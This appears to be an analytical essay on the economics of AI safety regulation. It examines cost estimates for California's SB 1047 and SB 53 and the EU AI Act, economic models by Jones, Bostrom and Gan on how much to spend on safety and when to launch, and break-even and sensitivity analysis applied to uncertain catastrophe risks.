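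### The study of SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to write safety plans before training a model, be able to shut it down, and submit to outside audits. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill and published a study of it by the consulting firm Encina Advisors. *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024) concludes that "substantial portions" of the state's AI-related industries would close or leave.

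Most of the study describes how large those industries are. Startups in the San Francisco Bay Area received $27.4 billion in 2023, more than half of the world's investment in AI startups. The study also lists 111,259 jobs, $24 billion in wages and about $1.86 billion in state income tax. Those three figures cover a statistical category that includes research in physics, engineering and much of the life sciences, so they greatly overstate the size of the AI industry. The study wrongly gives a rise in capital gains tax revenue from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion as 32 percent, when it is 132 percent.

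Encina's study doesn't estimate what share of the industry would close or leave because of the bill, which it would need to turn these totals into a cost. By the study's figures, California would lose about $19 million a year in income tax if 1 percent of the jobs disappeared, and about $930 million if half did.

Encina argues that companies would not know which models the bill covered or what they might be liable for. For the first point, it relies on an interview published by Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that also opposed the bill. The study suggests that companies might move to other states, but Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, pointed out that it would apply to any company doing business in California, wherever its headquarters were. And if a company did move to Texas, Texas would gain most of what California lost, so the cost to the country would be much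 smaller than the cost to California.

Encina Advisors' study put no value on any harm the bill might prevent, so it is an argument about one state's possible losses rather than a cost-benefit analysis. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so nobody can test the study's prediction.

### Estimates for the laws that passed

California enacted a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025. It applies most fully to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). These developers must report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but they can choose their own safety standards.

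The legislature's fiscal reviews estimate a bill's cost to the state, not to companies, and there appears to be no official figure for developers' costs. The law's penalties give a rough idea of its scale. The maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company in the top tier.

When the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, it published an estimate of compliance costs, using a study by the research institute CEPS and two consultancies. For a high-risk AI system costing about €170,000, such as one that screens job applicants, the Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000, or about 4 percent of the system's cost. Verification would add €3,000 to €7,500.

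The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organization receives money from technology companies, drew a very different conclusion from the same study. It predicted that the act would cost €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20 percent. CEPS researchers replied that the think tank had misused their 17 percent figure for extra costs. The figure applied only to companies that were not already doing any of the required work, and only to high-risk systems, which the researchers expected to be a small share of the market.

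Much of this dispute is about the baseline, which also caused many of the errors that Harrington and colleagues found. Neither estimate covers the act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, because legislators added them later. Those rules are the European ones most like SB 53.

### One percent, or far more?

Scott Alexander estimated the cost of US safety rules in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He put the annual budgets of the AI-testing nonprofits METR and Apollo Research at $5 million and $15 million, and allowed $25 million for a company to do similar work itself. He expected a model such as GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would add a thousandth or less to that cost.

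People at AI companies told Alexander that complexity, staffing and delay would bring the full cost to about 1 percent. He guessed that the next rules safety advocates want, outside audits and chip location tracking, might add another 1 percent. He puts US computing power at ten times China's, which a 2 percent overhead would reduce to about 9.8 times. He accepts that rules for schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI could do more damage, which would be hard to measure.

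The percentage depends on who is paying, since the same $25 million would be 5 percent of a $500 million training run. The 1 percent figure is also an informal judgment by unnamed insiders, who may know the business well but gave no calculation to check.

Rohit Krishnan replies in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* that companies can't separate safety work from everything else they do, and that extra coordination slows the whole organization. About 2.5 percent of Facebook's employees (2,000 of 80,000) work in its legal department, but Krishnan says the department's strain on the business is far greater than that. He also doubts that the talented young people AI companies want to hire would be interested in more compliance work.

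The Facebook example shows that a department's share of the staff is a poor measure of its effect. But Krishnan doesn't measure the effect either, and he accepts that the lawyers may prevent enough harm to justify the slowdown. He also criticizes the 1 to 2 percent estimate for counting only direct costs, although the insiders had already included delay in it. One reader commented on Strange Loop Canon that current compliance work on the most advanced models is mostly research-like testing, which people are generally happy to do.

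By Alexander's own estimate, a tenfold advantage in computing power equals a lead of one to two years. On that scale, a 2 percent overhead would shorten the United States' lead by three to six days, and a rule that set development back by one month would shorten it by at least five times as much. SB 53 doesn't make developers wait, since they can publish their reports on the day they release a model. The testing rule in the running example would make them wait, so Krishnan's objection is much stronger against it, although some waiting is worthwhile in economists' models of optimal delay.

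### A thousand possible worlds

Krishnan argues that Alexander is right only in some possible futures. He lists five variables: how fast AI takes off, how hard alignment is, how many companies have the best AI, how much regulation slows development, and how soon China catches up. Giving each variable four values produces 1,024 possible worlds. Krishnan asked the AI model Claude to choose probabilities and simulate these worlds. He does not claim the result is accurate, and notes that there could be a dozen more variables and that a change in one might affect another.

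The claim that "safety rules won't cost America the race" combines several claims. Someone could agree with Alexander about the cost of testing but reject his conclusion because they expect China to catch up quickly.

Counting worlds can't show how likely the conclusion is, because the count does not give their probabilities. Regulation has the mildest of its four effects on speed in 256 of the 1,024 worlds, but the combined probability of those worlds could be 5 percent or 95 percent. If the five variables are independent, an analyst has to choose 15 probabilities, three for each variable. If they can affect one another in any way, the number rises to 1,023. Claude had no data from which to calculate these probabilities, so its choices were subjective, like any other forecaster's. A sixth variable would raise the number of worlds to 4,096 without adding any evidence.

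Krishnan's simpler decision tree is more useful. It first splits on whether AI will improve itself rapidly, and both branches include paths where the answer depends on how much safety rules slow companies down. Researchers could measure at least part of that slowdown by comparing how long similar models take to reach the market under different rules.

### Lost innovation and stricter rules later

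Opponents of safety rules often say the largest cost is the products nobody will invent. Nobody can observe those products or a catastrophe that a rule prevented. Encina Advisors cites forecasts that generative AI could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. That is the value of the whole technology, but the cost of a rule is only the part it would destroy or delay. Advocates of regulation make the same mistake if they count the whole loss from a catastrophe as the benefit of a rule that removes a tenth of the risk.

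Economists have sometimes found evidence of lost innovation. In 1973 Sam Peltzman reported that the number of new drugs reaching the US market each year had fallen by more than half after a 1962 law required companies to prove that their drugs worked. New drugs also became rarer in Britain, which had not passed the same law, so the law was probably not the only cause. Still, Peltzman could count drugs before and after the law, while nobody has a comparable count for AI safety rules, most of which are less than two years old.

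A regulatory ratchet is the tendency of modest rules to grow into strict ones that governments never repeal. Krishnan's examples are financial regulation after 2008, aviation security after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and drug approval. Regulation grew in all three areas, so these examples can't show how often regulation grows in general. One of them is also a partial exception, since Congress loosened some of the post-2008 banking rules in 2018. In another area, Colorado postponed its AI discrimination law before it took effect.

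SB 53 is weaker evidence against a ratchet than it may seem. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) described a version that would have required annual outside audits from 2030. Legislators had dropped that requirement by September, but the ratchet claim is about what happens after a law passes, and they could still add audits later.

An analyst can add a ratchet to the formula in the same way as a catastrophe. If the AI testing rule raised the chance of a later rule with a net cost of $50 billion a year by ten percentage points, it would add $5 billion a year to the expected cost, more than twice the testing rule's direct cost. Alexander expects the opposite, because governments overreact after disasters and small rules now could prevent larger ones later. If the testing rule lowered the chance by ten points, it would cut the expected cost by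 $5 billion a year, enough to justify the rule even if the catastrophe were impossible. Nobody has the data to tell which guess is closer.

Whether the later rule's benefits exceed its costs depends on the probability of catastrophe. Someone who opposes the testing rule because it might lead to stricter rules has therefore already assumed that the risk is too low to justify them.

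## What do economic models of AI risk recommend, and why do they differ?

Economists and philosophers have built models that go further than the one-line formula. These models calculate how much a country should spend on AI safety, how much extinction risk it should accept in return for faster growth, or how long it should delay a dangerous system. Depending on the inputs, the best policy ranges from spending nothing to spending a sixth of national income or more, and from launching superintelligent AI immediately to waiting decades.

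### How much should a country spend on safety?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) begins by comparing AI risk with Covid-19. The disease carried a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, and Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP to limit it. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, so similar spending might make sense. Jones accepts that nobody knows whether 4 percent was the right amount for Covid, and then turns to a model.

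US agencies value a life at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per capita. This amount can exceed a year's income because the $10 million covers all of a person's remaining years.

In the model, a single extinction risk arrives at the end of a ten-year period. Until then, people divide their income between consumption and safety. They should keep adding to safety until another dollar would do as much good as consumption. That gives the spending condition:

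s / (1 − s) = E × δ × V

Here s is the share of GDP spent on safety, and δ is the risk of extinction. E is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1 percent. V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. An American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a remaining life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. With a risk of 1 percent and a cautious guess of 0.01 for E, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 0.018, so spending should be about 1.8 percent of GDP.

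In Jones's full model, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. For the United States, that is more than $4 trillion a year, over 2,000 times the cost of the AI testing rule in the running example. Jones assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The recommended share of GDP is much higher than the earlier 1.8 percent mainly because E is 0.275 in the full model instead of 0.01. Jones has no data for either value of E, because nobody has measured how much safety spending reduces the risk of extinction.

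He then varies the inputs one at a time. Halving either the risk or the value of a life lowers optimal spending to 8.3 percent of GDP. If money can remove only a fifth of the risk, optimal spending falls to 5.9 percent. These figures give no weight to future generations. Counting one future generation as large as today's population raises optimal spending to 29.5 percent.

The best level of spending stays above 5 percent throughout these results. They are a limited test of robustness, though, because Jones only halves and doubles the risk, while forecasters disagree by a factor of a hundred. The next table shows solutions to his equation for a wider range of risks, keeping his other baseline assumptions. The calculations treat the catastrophe in the two analysts' estimates as extinction and spread the risk from the 2022 tournament forecasts evenly over the years to 2100.

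| Whose estimate | Extinction risk over ten years | Best spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 0.05% | zero |
| Skeptical analyst | 0.1% | zero |
| Median AI expert | 0.4% | about 5% |
| Jones's baseline | 1% | 15.8% |
| Worried analyst | 9.6% | about 39% |

Optimal spending drops to zero when the risk is below about 0.24 percent, because even the first dollar would do more good as consumption. As a rough test, Jones multiplies the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate (0.5), the number of years (10), and what people would pay to eliminate that risk (0.6 of a year's GDP). Spending is worthwhile only if the product exceeds 1, and here it is 3. If spending were a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and spending would not be worthwhile.

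Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random. The best spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. These results depend on the ranges he chose for the inputs. He drew the risk from between zero and 2 percent, with every value equally likely, and when he raised the maximum to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP. The average isn't a spending recommendation, because a government that doesn't know which run describes the real world has to pick one budget, and the best single budget generally differs from the average of the best budgets for each run.

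### What would the money buy?

In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, presented at an economics conference, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York praises Jones for tackling an important problem despite the lack of data, but doubts the comparison with Covid. People knew how Covid killed and what staying at home cost. With AI, the danger is more speculative and it is less clear what safety spending would consist of. He notes that the United States spends only about 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP on climate change, where the trends are more predictable. Investment in AI was about 1 percent of GDP, so Jones's baseline implies investing roughly sixteen times as much in safety as in AI.

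Lashkari also questions whether a society can choose its safety spending separately from its pace of AI development. Most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect development. If a safety test delays a useful medical system by six months, people lose six months of its benefits, and Jones's model leaves out that loss. This objection applies more to mandatory testing than to paying for additional research.

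The source of the risk estimates is another concern. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Lashkari lists possible sources of bias, including the wording of the questions, and quotes critics who think the survey's organizers favored alarming results. Jones's 1 percent is already well below the survey's medians, but getting below 0.24 percent would take a much larger correction.

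Finally, Lashkari suggests allowing for ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown probabilities. An ambiguity-averse government would consider a range of probabilities and choose the policy that does best under the worst of them. This could raise or lower spending, depending on what the government is unsure about. If it were unsure only where the risk lies between zero and 2 percent, it would plan for 2 percent and spend 23.2 percent of GDP. If it were also unsure whether spending works at all, the worst case would be a 2 percent risk that no amount of money could reduce, and the government would spend nothing.

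### When is faster growth worth the risk?

Jones's earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), studies a different choice. Suppose AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent chance of extinction every year. A society can stop using AI at any time and keep its higher income, and the model calculates the best time to stop.

The answer depends on how much a year of life is worth compared with a year's consumption. Lashkari's slides give a value of about $250,000 today, or six times annual consumption. Another year of AI adds 10 percent to consumption but carries a 1 percent risk of losing everything, so the society should stop once a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them, and a year of life becomes worth more by comparison. How fast this happens depends on η, which measures how quickly an extra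 dollar loses value and also appeared in the climate debate.

| η | Years before stopping | Consumption at that point | Accumulated risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

The parameter η measures how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. When η is 1 (log utility), each doubling of income is as valuable as the one before, so people keep accepting the risk from AI for 40 years. When η is 2 or more, wealth can improve life only up to a limit, and most of the improvement comes early.

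Evidence about η doesn't settle whether to stop, because two reasonable ways of measuring it lead to opposite policies. Pindyck's range for economics and finance was 1.5 to at least 4, and at those values the society in Jones's model would stop within about a decade. Lashkari instead uses studies of how much more people pay for safety as their incomes rise, which imply an η of about 0.3 to 0.8. At those values the society would never stop, however much risk it accumulated.

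In the spending model, η hardly matters. Jones uses 2, and switching to 1 would raise optimal spending only from 15.8 to about 18 percent of GDP. The model takes the value of a life directly from US agencies, so η affects only how much people mind giving up consumption.

A commenter on the LessWrong thread *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth* found the growth model unpersuasive because its conclusion is close to its premise. People who don't care much about enormous wealth won't risk much to get it. That is a fair summary, but few people would have guessed that raising η from 1 to 2 cuts the acceptable risk from a third to a twenty-fifth. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, points out that economies also grow without advanced AI, and that allowing for this growth weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

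Jones found that a large risk can be justified even when η is high if AI lowers death rates as well as raising incomes. People would then be risking their lives to gain more life, so the falling value of extra income would matter much less.

### Counting the deaths that delay would cause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares launching superintelligent AI to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligent system might extend lives by curing most of what kills people. Each day of delay therefore means losing lives that the system might have saved.

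His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would cut everyone's annual risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, for an average of about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives more expected years of life when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

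This holds for any x below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent. The 97 percent figure is only where the two options give equal life expectancy, since this model doesn't include the option of waiting until the technology is safer.

Waiting is better as long as another year of safety work would save more lives than the delay would lose. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20 percent and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year, so the next year of work would lower it by 2 percentage points. In Bostrom's model, 2.5 percent of people die each year from ordinary causes, and 80 percent of them would have survived a launch, so a year's delay also loses about 2 percent of people. The best policy is then to launch within months. If the chance of disaster is 50 percent, a year of work lowers it by 5 points and the delay loses only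 1.25 percent of people, so it is better to wait. The table shows some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, before any discounting of future years.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
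| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits are best when the risk starts high and safety work makes slow but steady progress. If progress is very fast, the work is soon done, and if it is very slow, waiting barely reduces the risk. Discounting future years at 3 percent lengthens many of the waits, because most of the 1,400 years are far away. For example, with a 50 percent risk falling by 1 percent a year, discounting changes the best policy from launching now to waiting 29 years.

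A government that cared only about whether humanity survives would ignore the ordinary deaths. Delay would then be harmful only if something else might wipe out humanity in the meantime. Binder (2021) used a rule of this kind in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be worth taking. If the other dangers add up to 0.1 percent a year, and the risk from AI starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, this government would wait about 29 years, compared with eight months when the ordinary deaths count.

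The result also depends on the assumed 1,400-year life expectancy. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the recommended wait would grow from eight months to nearly eleven years. Bostrom calls his assumption conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infectious diseases. That makes sense if superintelligence can stop aging, but its ability to do so is as speculative as the risk of extinction.

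His figure for ordinary deaths is also too high for short delays. The 170,000 deaths a day come to about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year, but the model uses 2.5 percent. It assumes that people of every age have the same annual risk of death, and a 2.5 percent risk gives them another 40 years of life on average. Most deaths actually come late in life, so far fewer people would die during a short delay than the model implies. With the actual death rate, the eight-month wait would be roughly a decade.

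Bostrom acknowledges that old and sick people have more reason to hurry than young and healthy ones. Under his model, a person with ten years to live should want an immediate launch at a 20 percent risk, while a person with sixty years to live should prefer to wait about four years. He also considers a medical breakthrough that arrives before superintelligence and makes it safer to wait. In one scenario, the breakthrough lengthens the best pause at a 50 percent risk from 1.3 years to 6.3. But he does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is.

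In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's paper on ethical grounds. He says it leaves out future generations, even though many living people care about them. He thinks most people would refuse to trade a serious chance of dying soon for a chance of living to 1,000. He also argues that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a subject Bostrom does not discuss. Bostrom acknowledges that he considers only people alive today and that other factors belong in a final judgment. This answers the charge that he overlooked future people, but not the objection about consent, which applies to the people he does count.

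Bostrom's more detailed models favor moving quickly until a superintelligent system is nearly ready, then pausing for some months or a few years before releasing it. He expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the finished system. He also warns that a badly managed pause could push development into less careful countries or the military, or turn into a permanent ban. He doesn't give these dangers probabilities, and he says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

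### What if nobody knows how well safety research works?

Bostrom's calculations take the yearly fall in risk as given, but a government has to set the pace of development before it knows how quickly safety research will succeed. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) studies a government that makes two promises. The first is a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe. The second is a deadline, which limits how far AI development may fall behind its full-speed schedule, so that a rival country cannot take the lead.

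In Gan's model, an AI company divides its computing power among serving customers, building stronger systems and researching safety. The danger comes from both operating the current system and each step to a stronger one. Slowing down prolongs the first danger and doesn't reduce the second, unless the company uses the time to learn how to make its systems safer.

The numbers come from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. It expects the dangerous period to last 18 months at full speed, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. It also thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up, so development can take 30 months at most. Without safety research, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as Gan's ceiling allows. To bring it under the ceiling, the company would have to halve the danger almost six times. If the company put all its computing power into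 safety, each halving would take about three months, and all of them together would take 17.2 months.

The 17.2 months fit within the 30-month limit, but that figure assumes safety research is as productive as Gan estimates. If it is less productive, the required delay grows in inverse proportion, and it exceeds 30 months once productivity falls below 57 percent (17.2/30) of the estimate. No policy can then meet both the ceiling and the 30-month limit, so a government that can't rule out such low productivity must loosen the ceiling or accept a longer delay.

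Gan also describes a policy that works if productivity is at least 69 percent of the estimate. The company spends a year on safety research alone, then follows its original AI development schedule a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can match its original pace with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for safety. Even at 69 percent, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 percent. Customers get nothing for the first 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. If the government could be sure that productivity was at least as high as Gan's estimate, customers would lose only 4.1 percent under another version of the policy, with the same 8 percent risk.

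In the worst case, safety research achieves nothing, and limiting the computing power for building stronger systems makes the world less safe because dangerous systems are in use for longer. One such limit raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

Gan and Bostrom also disagree about when to pause. In Gan's main scenario, an early pause is best because what researchers learn from weak systems still protects people from strong ones. A pause in the middle of the period is clearly better only if research gets more productive as AI improves and half of the early knowledge becomes outdated. Bostrom prefers a late pause because he expects the biggest gains to come from studying the finished system. Researchers could partly settle this by testing how well safety methods developed on older AI models work on newer ones.

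Gan's estimate of how productive safety research is depends on a forecast. The AI Futures Project thinks that a system of outside safety reviews would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treats those reviews as a one-year pause and calculates how productive safety research must be to produce that result. If the forecast had been 60 percent instead of 40, the same calculation would give a productivity about 0.4 times as high, and no policy could then meet the same ceiling and deadline.

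### Which conclusions survive a change of inputs?

| Model | Main inputs | Source of the inputs | Result | A change that reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, safety spending | 1% risk in ten years, half of it removable; $10 million per life | Value of life from US agencies; the rest assumed | Spend 15.8% of GDP a year | A risk below 0.24%: spend nothing |
| Jones, growth | 10% growth; 1% annual risk; η of 1 | Growth and risk assumed; studies disagree about η | Accept a 33% risk | An η of 2: accept about 4% |
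| Bostrom | 20% risk, falling by a tenth a year; 1,400 more years of life | Risk and progress assumed; lifespan from death rates of healthy 20-year-olds | Wait 8 months | Only 20 extra years of life: wait 11 years |
| Gan | 30 months available; final system 57 times too dangerous; productivity of safety research | Mostly forecasts by the AI Futures Project | Both promises are possible | Productivity below 57% of the estimate: they are not |

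Jones's spending model and Bostrom's main models both ignore future generations, yet Jones's supports enormous spending while Bostrom's often favor launching AI quickly. These results are compatible because Jones asks how much money to spend and Bostrom asks how long to wait. A country could pay heavily for safety research while delaying AI very little, and the research money would be valuable even to someone who wanted to launch soon. Suppose the starting risk in Bostrom's model is 20 percent, and extra funding makes it fall by half each year instead of by a tenth. The best launch date would move from eight months away to 2.6 years away, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19 percent to about 3 percent.

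People therefore don't have to care about the distant future to support spending on AI safety. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes in general. But the case for spending still depends on the risk not being too small, and Jones's model gives a budget of zero for the skeptical analyst.

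The productivity of safety work matters in every model that includes it. If safety work removed no risk, the society in Jones's model would spend nothing on it, the society in Bostrom's would gain nothing by waiting, and the government in Gan's could make matters worse by slowing down. Two people who agreed on the probability of catastrophe, which is the focus of public arguments about AI risk, could still support opposite policies because one trusts safety research more than the other. Productivity is also at least partly easier to study than extinction, because researchers can test whether a safety method reduces dangerous behavior in existing systems.

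The more precise results are much less reliable, and none is a sound basis for a budget or a launch date. The 33 percent acceptable risk depends on η, and the eight-month wait depends on the length of future lives and an unrealistic pattern of deaths. Jones's 15.8 percent depends on both the size of the risk and how much of it money can remove.

### Do the US proposals of 2026 come with such an analysis?

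The pacing proposals that Gan examines contain parts of a cost-benefit analysis. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested several ways to slow the leading US companies, including a temporary pause, minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, and a limit of 1 percent a month on the existential risk from each company. Unlike most advocates, the group published its own estimates of the danger and of how long a rival would need to catch up. But these estimates are subjective probabilities and judgments, like those in the forecasting tournament.

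In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that slower progress could give safety work an extra year or two, and that current AI models make this work far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan points out that this is a reason for optimism but does not give regulators a number they can use. Gan's paper quantifies both the risk and the cost to customers but never converts them into a common unit, so it can show which policy is cheaper or safer, but not whether the added safety is worth the cost.

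A law requiring government approval for new AI models would not need a cost-benefit analysis either. Executive Order 12866 applies to federal agencies, not to Congress, so the first official analysis might appear only when an agency wrote rules to carry out the law. The agency would then have to choose a value for the productivity of safety research or explain why it could not.

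## Can break-even and sensitivity analysis discipline a guess?

An agency that can't defend a single value for the probability of a catastrophe can still work out which values would change its decision. In break-even analysis, the analyst finds the probability at which a precaution's expected benefits would equal its costs, then asks whether the harm could credibly be that likely. When there are several unknowns, the analyst can use sensitivity analysis, varying the inputs to see which of them change the answer.

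### How many attacks would justify the spending?

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States sharply increased its spending on domestic security. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011), the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart report that they searched the Department of Homeland Security's documents for the likelihood of an attack and found only words such as "high" and "imminent". So they calculated how many attacks it would take to justify the spending.

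They put the increase at $75 billion a year and assumed this spending removed 45 percent of the risk, on top of the 50 percent that older measures and public vigilance removed. Both choices favor the spending, since the $75 billion leaves out airport delays, private security and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The break-even formula then gives the number of attacks at which the spending breaks even.

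| Loss per attack | Example | Attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | A successful version of the 2010 Times Square car bomb | 1,667 a year |
| $1 billion | | 167 a year |
| $5 billion | London bombings of 2005, at most | 33 a year |
| $200 billion | September 11 | about 1 a year |
| $5 trillion | Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Terminal | 1 in 30 years |

Mueller and Stewart describe these as the attacks that the spending would have to avert. But by their formula, they are the attacks that would succeed without the spending, which would avert 45 percent of them. For the smallest kind of attack, that 45 percent is 750 a year, or about two a day.

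Most of these thresholds are far too high, which is clear even without a precise forecast. In the years after 2001, Muslim extremists killed 200 to 300 people a year worldwide outside war zones. No other attack in history had matched the scale of September 11. A defender of the spending could reply that attacks were rare because the spending worked. Mueller and Stewart answer that even if every plot exposed in the United States since 2001 had succeeded, the death toll would have been far below one September 11 a year. That answer doesn't account for any plots that the new security deterred.

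The last row is different because there is no record of nuclear terrorism to compare with its rate of one bomb in 30 years. Mueller and Stewart say that anyone who finds that rate believable should pay for measures specifically against nuclear terrorism. This is sensible advice, but it changes the policy being evaluated and doesn't settle the probability of an attack. *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, which applies the same method, concludes only that the spending increase was probably too large.

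### Benefits that nobody can price

In *The Limits of Quantification*, Sunstein (2014) defends break-even analysis as the best way to handle benefits that agencies can't quantify. An agency may know the least or the most that a benefit could be worth. It can also compare the benefit with something it has already priced, such as a heart attack or a death. If it can do neither, he wants it to state the conditions under which the rule's benefits would justify its costs.

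The Justice Department used break-even analysis for its 2012 rules against prison rape. The rules would cost about $470 million a year. The department could not predict how many rapes they would prevent, but it calculated that preventing 1,671 of an estimated 260,000 a year would be enough to justify the cost. Sunstein finds this reasonable but says the department should have explained why it expected to prevent that many.

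Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, points out another weakness in the same case. Break-even analysis compares a rule with doing nothing, so a rule can pass even if a stricter or milder version would do more good. Several people urged the department to adopt stricter standards because the proposed ones passed so easily, but the department declined.

Sunstein also tries the method on a rule requiring rear-view cameras in cars. The rule's costs exceeded its quantified benefits by about $200 million. He suggests that easier parking might be worth $30 per car, and his 2014 draft multiplies this by 60,000 cars to get $180 million. The product is $1.8 million, so reaching $180 million would take six million cars that would otherwise lack cameras. Readers can catch the error and check the corrected number of cars against car sales because Sunstein wrote the numbers down.

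### Is a threshold easier to judge than a number?

Someone who calls a break-even threshold credible is relying on a prior, so the analysis still seems to end in a guess. Sunstein largely accepts this for the hardest cases, such as a rule that would reduce the risk of a financial crisis by an unknown amount. He writes that an agency that goes ahead with such a rule is choosing precaution, "relying on a hunch, or stating the conclusion". But he argues that the analysis at least shows people what they would have to believe, and lets them revisit the decision when they learn more.

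A stronger reply is that people can often agree on whether a risk is above or below a threshold without agreeing on a specific estimate. Farber, who is otherwise doubtful about the method, accepts that this is less demanding than agreeing on an estimate. An expert who can't defend an estimate of 15 percent may still be confident that the risk is above 10 percent.

How much break-even analysis helps depends on where the break-even probability falls relative to people's estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 exercise, both groups' estimates were well above the break-even probability for a catastrophe that kills everyone, so they could agree that the testing rule passes the cost-benefit test.

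For the $10 trillion catastrophe, the break-even probability is 0.2 percent a year, in the middle of the disputed range. The forecasts of the institute's expert panel, spread evenly over the years to 2050, come to about 0.08 percent a year for an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity and 4 percent a year for an AI event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. A $10 trillion catastrophe is between the two in size, so its probability could be above or below break-even.

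People may also judge the same threshold differently depending on how an analyst presents it. An annual risk of one in 500 is equivalent to a risk of about 14 percent over 75 years, but it sounds smaller. Sunstein noticed a similar problem in a rule on wheelchair access to bathrooms. The Justice Department justified the rule partly by showing that its benefits would exceed its costs if users valued access at about $2 a visit, which comes to $1,200 a year for someone who makes 600 visits.

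Farber's most important warning is about unlikely but extreme possibilities. Suppose an official is 90 percent sure that the annual risk is 0.01 percent but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is 3 percent. The official would probably say that the risk is below the 0.2 percent line. But an expected-value calculation uses the average, which is 0.31 percent, so the rule passes. Knowing which side of the line is more likely is therefore not enough to judge the average.

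Farber adds that agencies turn to break-even analysis when they know too little to make an estimate, so their upper and lower bounds may be unreliable too. He notes that Sunstein offers no experiments or reviews of past rules showing that the method leads to better decisions than officials' unaided judgment. Farber calls the case for the method unproven, though he has no such evidence against it either.

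### Changing one input at a time

The break-even probability is 0.2 percent if the testing rule costs $2 billion a year and removes a tenth of the risk, but both figures are uncertain. Suppose the annual probability of catastrophe (p) could be from 0.01 to 1 percent, the share of the risk removed (e) from 2 to 20 percent, and the annual cost (C) from $1 billion to $10 billion.

In a one-way sensitivity analysis, the analyst picks a central value for every input, then varies one input across its range while holding the others constant. With central values of 0.1 percent, 10 percent and $2 billion, the rule has a net cost of $1 billion a year.

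| Input that changes | At its lowest value | At its highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | −$1.9 billion | +$8 billion |
| Share of risk removed | −$1.8 billion | zero |
| Cost | zero | −$9 billion |

Only the probability can make the rule's benefits exceed its costs, so an analyst might report that nothing else could justify the rule. One-way analysis is often useful for finding such a decisive input. Quiggin (2006) points out in *Sensitivity analysis* that the method quickly identifies the rate of time preference as the crucial number in the Stern Review of climate policy.

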